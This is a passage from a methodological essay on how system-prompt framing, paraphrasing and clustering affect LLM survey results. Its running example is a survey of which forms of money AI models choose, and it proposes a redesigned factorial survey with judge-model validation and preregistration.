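Saving and settlement are different tasks, so 0.524 is roughly how far a real change of question can move the answers. If changing the model's role from agent to adviser moved the savings answers by 0.5, the role would affect them about as much as the question does. The same calculation for payments and settlement, which are much more alike, gives 0.149.

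These distances pool all 36 models, which can hide changes in individual models' answers. If half the models switched from Bitcoin to stablecoins and the other half did the reverse, the pooled distance would be zero. Researchers should also calculate the distance for each model and report the average, which is never smaller than the pooled distance.

In the second example, nine models ranked the same eight instruments under Wu's eight frames. Bitcoin's top-three rate averages 54.1% across the frames, with a range of 97.8 points. Only one of the eight rates is within ten points of the average. Two frames picked at random differ by 46.0 points on average.

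The frame accounts for about 51% of the variance in whether Bitcoin reached the top three. The rest comes from differences between models and from the order of the options. Bitcoin usually ranked above Treasury bills under five of the frames and below them under three, so their usual order changes in 15 of the 28 possible pairs of frames.

In the institute's survey, by contrast, the role of money explains only about 14% of the variance in whether an answer was Bitcoin, even though the distance between savings and settlement is 0.524. The two numbers are consistent because the distance compares only the two most different roles, while the variance share covers all four and is lowered by large differences between models.

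The share of variance that a prompt explains also depends on which outcome is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in the ideas' originality but only 4.2% in the number of ideas. Another 12.1% of the variance in originality came from prompts working better on some models than on others. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) counts such interactions as part of the prompt's influence, which seems right, because a frame can change every model's answer and still have no average effect.

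### How much would any rewording change?

A change in the answers doesn't show that the model reacted to the part of the frame being studied. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure by itself doesn't show gender bias.

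They then reanalyzed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing did, and all five involved colorful language and the smaller model.

Repeating the same question is a weaker check than paraphrasing it. In the same reanalysis, the difference exceeded the variation from repeated sampling in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 it did not significantly exceed the variation from paraphrasing. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's temperature test therefore can't replace paraphrasing.

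The paraphrase should also change about as much text as the frame does. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. In the institute's system prompt, the sentence with the eight criteria has 32 of the 146 words, so a fair baseline for deleting it would be a paraphrase that alters about a fifth of the prompt.

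This method can be too strict because some paraphrases slightly change the meaning, which inflates the baseline. It still detects large effects easily. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 points above the paraphrase baseline. Frame effects as large as those in Wu's rankings should also easily exceed the baseline.

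Total variation distance also needs a baseline because it is almost never zero. Suppose a model picks Bitcoin and a stablecoin equally often under every wording. Two batches of 21 answers will still differ by about 0.12 on average, by chance. Researchers can correct for this by calculating the distance between paraphrases, using batches of the same size, and subtracting it from the measured distance.

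Yang and colleagues recommend measures based on the model's probability for each answer, because these detect shifts too small to change the answer itself. This works for multiple-choice questions put to downloadable models. For free-text answers from models such as Claude, researchers have to estimate the probabilities by asking each question many times.

### Why 9,072 answers are not 9,072 observations

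The usual 95% margin of error on the savings result is

1.96 × √(0.791 × 0.209 / 2,268) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

This formula assumes that the 2,268 answers are independent, but they came from only seven scenarios, each answered 324 times. If Bitcoin happens to suit one scenario, all 324 answers to that scenario lean toward Bitcoin.

Some of the answers are also near-copies, because the Bitcoin Policy Institute used three seeds even at temperature 0. About 1,680 of the 9,072 answers are repeats of this kind, all from the 30 models that accepted a temperature setting.

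Survey statisticians handle clustered answers with the design effect, which *GYROval* applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of answers per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective number of observations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, had 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, or 2,400 in total, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones.

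More repetition helps very little once the correlation is high. As n grows, the effective sample size of a cluster approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. The ceiling ranged from 1.04 to 3.13 independent ratings across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, and was three or less in nearly all of them.

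For the money survey, a simpler approach is to average the answers to each scenario and treat the seven averages as the data. The institute doesn't publish these averages, so the spread between them has to be a guess. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin is

2.447 × 20 / √7 = 18.5 points,

where 2.447 replaces 1.96 because seven is a small sample. A standard deviation of 10 points would give 9.2. The guess of 20 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 between answers to the same scenario, close to the 0.258 in *Who Gets Named*, so it isn't far-fetched.

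Bitcoin's share for savings could then be anywhere from about 61% to 98%. It would still lead, since stablecoins came second with 6.7%. But for settlement, stablecoins led Bitcoin by only 12.5 points, and a different set of seven settlement questions could plausibly have put Bitcoin ahead.

The right margin depends on how broad the claim is. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. If the institute claims only that these models answered these seven scenarios in this way, a margin of 1.7 points is more than enough. A broader claim about how AI models prefer to save requires a margin closer to 18.5 points.

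Each model's 63 savings answers also form a cluster. *GYROval* notes that the standard corrections work poorly with fewer than about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. The institute had 36 models and 28 scenarios, so even a careful analysis of its data would slightly understate the uncertainty.

The choice of wording adds uncertainty to the estimated effect. Awuni and colleagues estimated an average effect of 30.4 points, with a 95% interval of 28.4 to 32.3 when they treated their three phrasings as fixed. When they also resampled the phrasings, the interval became more than five times as wide, from 20.7 to 42.0.

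The institute can't do even this for its system prompt, because it used only one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of a survey's average. Leaving out the interaction terms, it is roughly

variance = (scenario variance / N) + (prompt variance / V) + (judge variance / M) + (remaining noise / total answers),

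with N scenarios, V prompts and M judge models. Extra answers shrink only the last term. With V = 1, the prompt variance counts in full, and nobody can estimate it, since one prompt has no spread. A standard deviation of just 10 points between reasonable system prompts would by itself mean a margin of about 20 points.

Collecting more data under one setup can make the reported margin of error less trustworthy. Messing tested this with votes on pairs of chatbot responses, scored by judge models. With one judge and one prompt, the 95% interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 pairs, because the interval kept narrowing around the result for that judge and prompt.

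### A test for surveys with several wordings

Using several wordings creates a problem for ordinary statistical tests. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) describes the problem and solves it. Its example is a market survey in which a language model plays many different shoppers. Each shopper reads that a customer wants to buy either sneakers or boots, and answers yes or no to whether they would be interested too. Helm and Priebe wrote 50 paraphrases of the sneaker message and 25 of the boot message.

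A common way to analyze this is the sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer sneakers and checks whether the count is further from half than coin flips would produce. The test is valid only if the shoppers' answers are independent, but they all read the same paraphrases. If "trainers" sounds more appealing than "athletic casual shoes", it sways many shoppers at once, and the test wrongly counts their answers as independent.

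To measure this problem, Helm and Priebe split the sneaker paraphrases into two halves and tested one against the other. Both halves described the same product, so a test at the 5% level should have produced a false positive in about 5% of trials. With 50 shoppers, the sign test produced one in 31% to 72% of trials for nine of the ten models; the tenth model always said yes. Adding shoppers made the problem worse. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, another standard choice, fails for the same reason.

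Their replacement treats the wordings as the units:

1. For each pair of wordings, one per message, average the difference in "yes" answers over all shoppers.
2. Average these differences over all the pairs to get the observed effect.
3. Flip the sign of each pair's difference at random and recalculate the average. If the messages are really equivalent, each difference was as likely to come out positive as negative.
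4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of recalculated averages at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Suppose six pairs of wordings give differences of 8, 7, 6, −2, 4 and 1 percentage points, for an average of 4. There are 64 ways to assign plus or minus signs to these six differences, and six of those ways give an average of at least 4 points in either direction. The p-value is therefore 6/64, or 9.4%, which is weak evidence regardless of how many shoppers took part.

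In the sneaker comparison with 50 shoppers, this test gave a false positive in 2% to 8% of trials. For Qwen3-32B, using more wordings worked better than repeating each one more often when the total number of runs was fixed. With 20 wordings and 5 repeats of each, the test detected the real difference between sneakers and boots 90% of the time, compared with 29% for 5 wordings and 20 repeats of each.

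Five wordings are too few for this test. They allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest exact p-value is 2/32, or 6.3%, and no result can be significant at the 5% level. Helm and Priebe sample the patterns at random, which lets a p-value fall below 5% by luck. With fewer than six wordings, adding shoppers can't make the test certain to detect a real effect, although Helm and Priebe state that it does for any number of wordings.

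The same reasoning applies to the money survey, where 36 models replace the shoppers and one shared system prompt replaces the paraphrases.

### A better money survey

A redesigned survey would vary the parts of the frame separately and in every combination:

| Part of the frame | Versions |
|---|---|
| Role | An autonomous agent, a household's financial adviser, or none |
| Criteria | The published eight, none, or a mirror list that favors fiat money |
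| Instructions on neutrality and disclaimers | Present or absent |
| Constraint in the scenario | Present or removed |

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, or cells. With 28 scenarios and three paraphrases in each cell, each model gives 3,024 responses, compared with 252 in the original. At the original survey's average of about 1,143 tokens per response, that is roughly 3.5 million tokens per model, which is still manageable. A version with only the seven savings scenarios needs 756 calls per model.

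The mirror list should have eight items and be about as long as the original. It could include properties that the original omits, such as legal tender status and deposit insurance. It should favor banks as strongly as the original disfavors them, even if that makes it unfair, so that the two results bracket the effect of the list.

Crossing the parts matters because they can change one another's effects. The eight criteria might barely affect the answers of a household's adviser but strongly affect those of an agent that already expresses doubt that a bank would accept it. A survey that changed one part at a time could miss this difference. Researchers can add an agent with an owner and a bank account as a fourth role, which raises the total to 48 cells and 4,032 calls.

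Many scenarios have no constraint to remove, so their two versions will be identical. Those calls are still useful for measuring how much the answers vary when the text doesn't change.

If each cell used the same three wordings of its system prompt for all 28 scenarios, a quirk in one wording would affect every scenario, and the survey would repeat the mistake that Helm and Priebe found. Three wordings are also too few for their test. A better plan is to write 12 wordings for each cell and give each scenario three of them, so that each wording covers seven scenarios. This takes no extra calls. To compare two roles, researchers can pair the wordings that cover the same scenarios and flip the signs of the 12 differences.

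The paraphrases also provide the noise baseline. Researchers measure how often two wordings of the same scenario lead to different choices within a cell, then compare that rate with how often choices differ between cells. Each comparison is between two single answers, so random sampling inflates both rates equally. If the top choice differs in 20% of pairs within cells and 22% of pairs between roles, the role has little effect on the choice.

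People should check the wordings before the survey starts. Awuni and colleagues had pairs of native speakers review messages, and even they agreed on whether to accept a message in only 29 of 36 cases.

For one model, each role would have 252 savings answers spread over 12 cells, enough to detect a shift of 15 or 20 points. Each cell would have only 21, so its percentages would be rough. If Bitcoin still led for savings with no role, no criteria and no constraint, the institute's main finding would be much stronger. If it led only in the agent cells, the finding would reflect the assigned role.

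### Checking the judge model

Human coders should label a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's labels, with two coders for each answer. Simple agreement is a misleading score when one category dominates. A judge that labeled every savings answer as Bitcoin would match a perfect coder 79.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

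The lazy judge's kappa is 0, and a perfect judge's is 1.

The judge's mistakes may depend on the frame, so an overall kappa isn't enough. Models hedge and recommend mixtures more as advisers than as agents. If the judge wrongly counted 10% of adviser answers as Bitcoin but only 2% of agent answers, it would hide 8 points of a real difference between the roles. The sample should therefore include a few hundred answers per role, with extra split and conditional answers, and researchers should report the judge's errors separately for each role.

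Using several judge models would help too. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements over particular responses added 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, while a far larger design reduced it by only another 5%. Judges probably disagree less about which form of money an answer recommends than about whether a response is safe. Messing suggests running a small pilot to find out which source of variation is worth paying to reduce in a given study.

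### What to fix in advance and what to publish

A survey with 36 cells offers 36 chances to find a headline result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of picking Bitcoin for savings in every cell. With 21 answers per cell, the highest share will average about 73%. Deliberately searching for a result can distort the findings more. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which the right choice of model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects.

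Researchers should therefore publish their main measure, comparisons and thresholds before collecting any answers. They might call a savings preference robust only if the same form of money ranks first under all nine combinations of role and criteria. They could call a role effect large only if the distance is at least 0.15 above the paraphrase baseline, which is about the distance between payments and settlement. These thresholds are judgment calls, but choosing them early prevents researchers from fitting them to the results.

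Researchers also need to correct for the number of tests. In Huang and Lee's vaccine survey, the prompt seemed to affect how well the predictions agreed with real answers in ten of 24 comparisons. Seven of the ten remained significant after a standard correction for false discoveries, and five after the stricter Bonferroni correction.

Afterward, the authors should release enough for others to redo the analysis:

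- every prompt, including paraphrases and any frames they tried and dropped
- exact model versions, dates and sampling settings
- all responses, with the labels from judges and human coders
- counts for each model, scenario and cell, with refusals in their own category.

Refusals matter because models will probably refuse more often without the ban on disclaimers. If a model declines to choose in half its answers and picks Bitcoin in most of the rest, a percentage that leaves out the refusals would overstate how often it picks Bitcoin.

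The headline should also state the frame, so readers can see what the models were responding to. For example, "AI models prefer Bitcoin" could become "Told to act as autonomous agents and given eight criteria, AI models mostly chose Bitcoin for savings."

### Is there a neutral frame?

One might object that this criticism assumes a neutral way to ask the question, when none exists. If the prompt gives no role or criteria, the model supplies its own, and the mirror list is as slanted as the original. If every frame biases the answers, the institute's frame seems as legitimate as any other.

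No frame is neutral, at least for questions about money. A neutral frame is easier to write when the options can swap places in a sentence. Mahajan and colleagues used five templates, such as "Prioritize A over B" and "Prioritize B over A", which treat any two values alike. A list of criteria for choosing between forms of money can't be symmetrical in this way, because speed and deposit insurance favor different instruments whatever order they are listed in.

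Researchers can do without a neutral frame by declaring a set of frames and reporting the answers under all of them. *Value Leakage* (2026) does this for an experiment in which models estimated a quantity and a note told them that their estimate would decide which cause received a donation. The paper gives results for all eleven versions of the note that the researchers tried, with 180 answers per model for each version.

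*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on separating sources of variation in model ratings, calls the choice of admissible prompts "a substantive decision, not a technical one". This choice can greatly change how much variation is attributed to the prompts. In work with a multiple-choice test, Messing excluded one prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many of the responses to it broke off early. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

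The average across Wu's frames also depends largely on which frames are chosen. Bitcoin's average top-three rate is 54.1% across all the frames, 39.4% without the crisis and agent frames, and 79.4% without the three frames in which Treasury bills usually beat Bitcoin.

It therefore makes sense to average results over equivalent rewordings, which ask the same question, but to report results for roles, criteria and constraints separately so that readers can apply their own weights. Letting critics suggest some of the frames would also help. If the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a banking association each wrote half of them and Bitcoin still led for savings in every one, it would lead under any choice of weights.

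A company that wants to predict its own agents' choices has an easier task, because it doesn't need a neutral system prompt. It can test the prompt it plans to use, along with a dozen rewordings.
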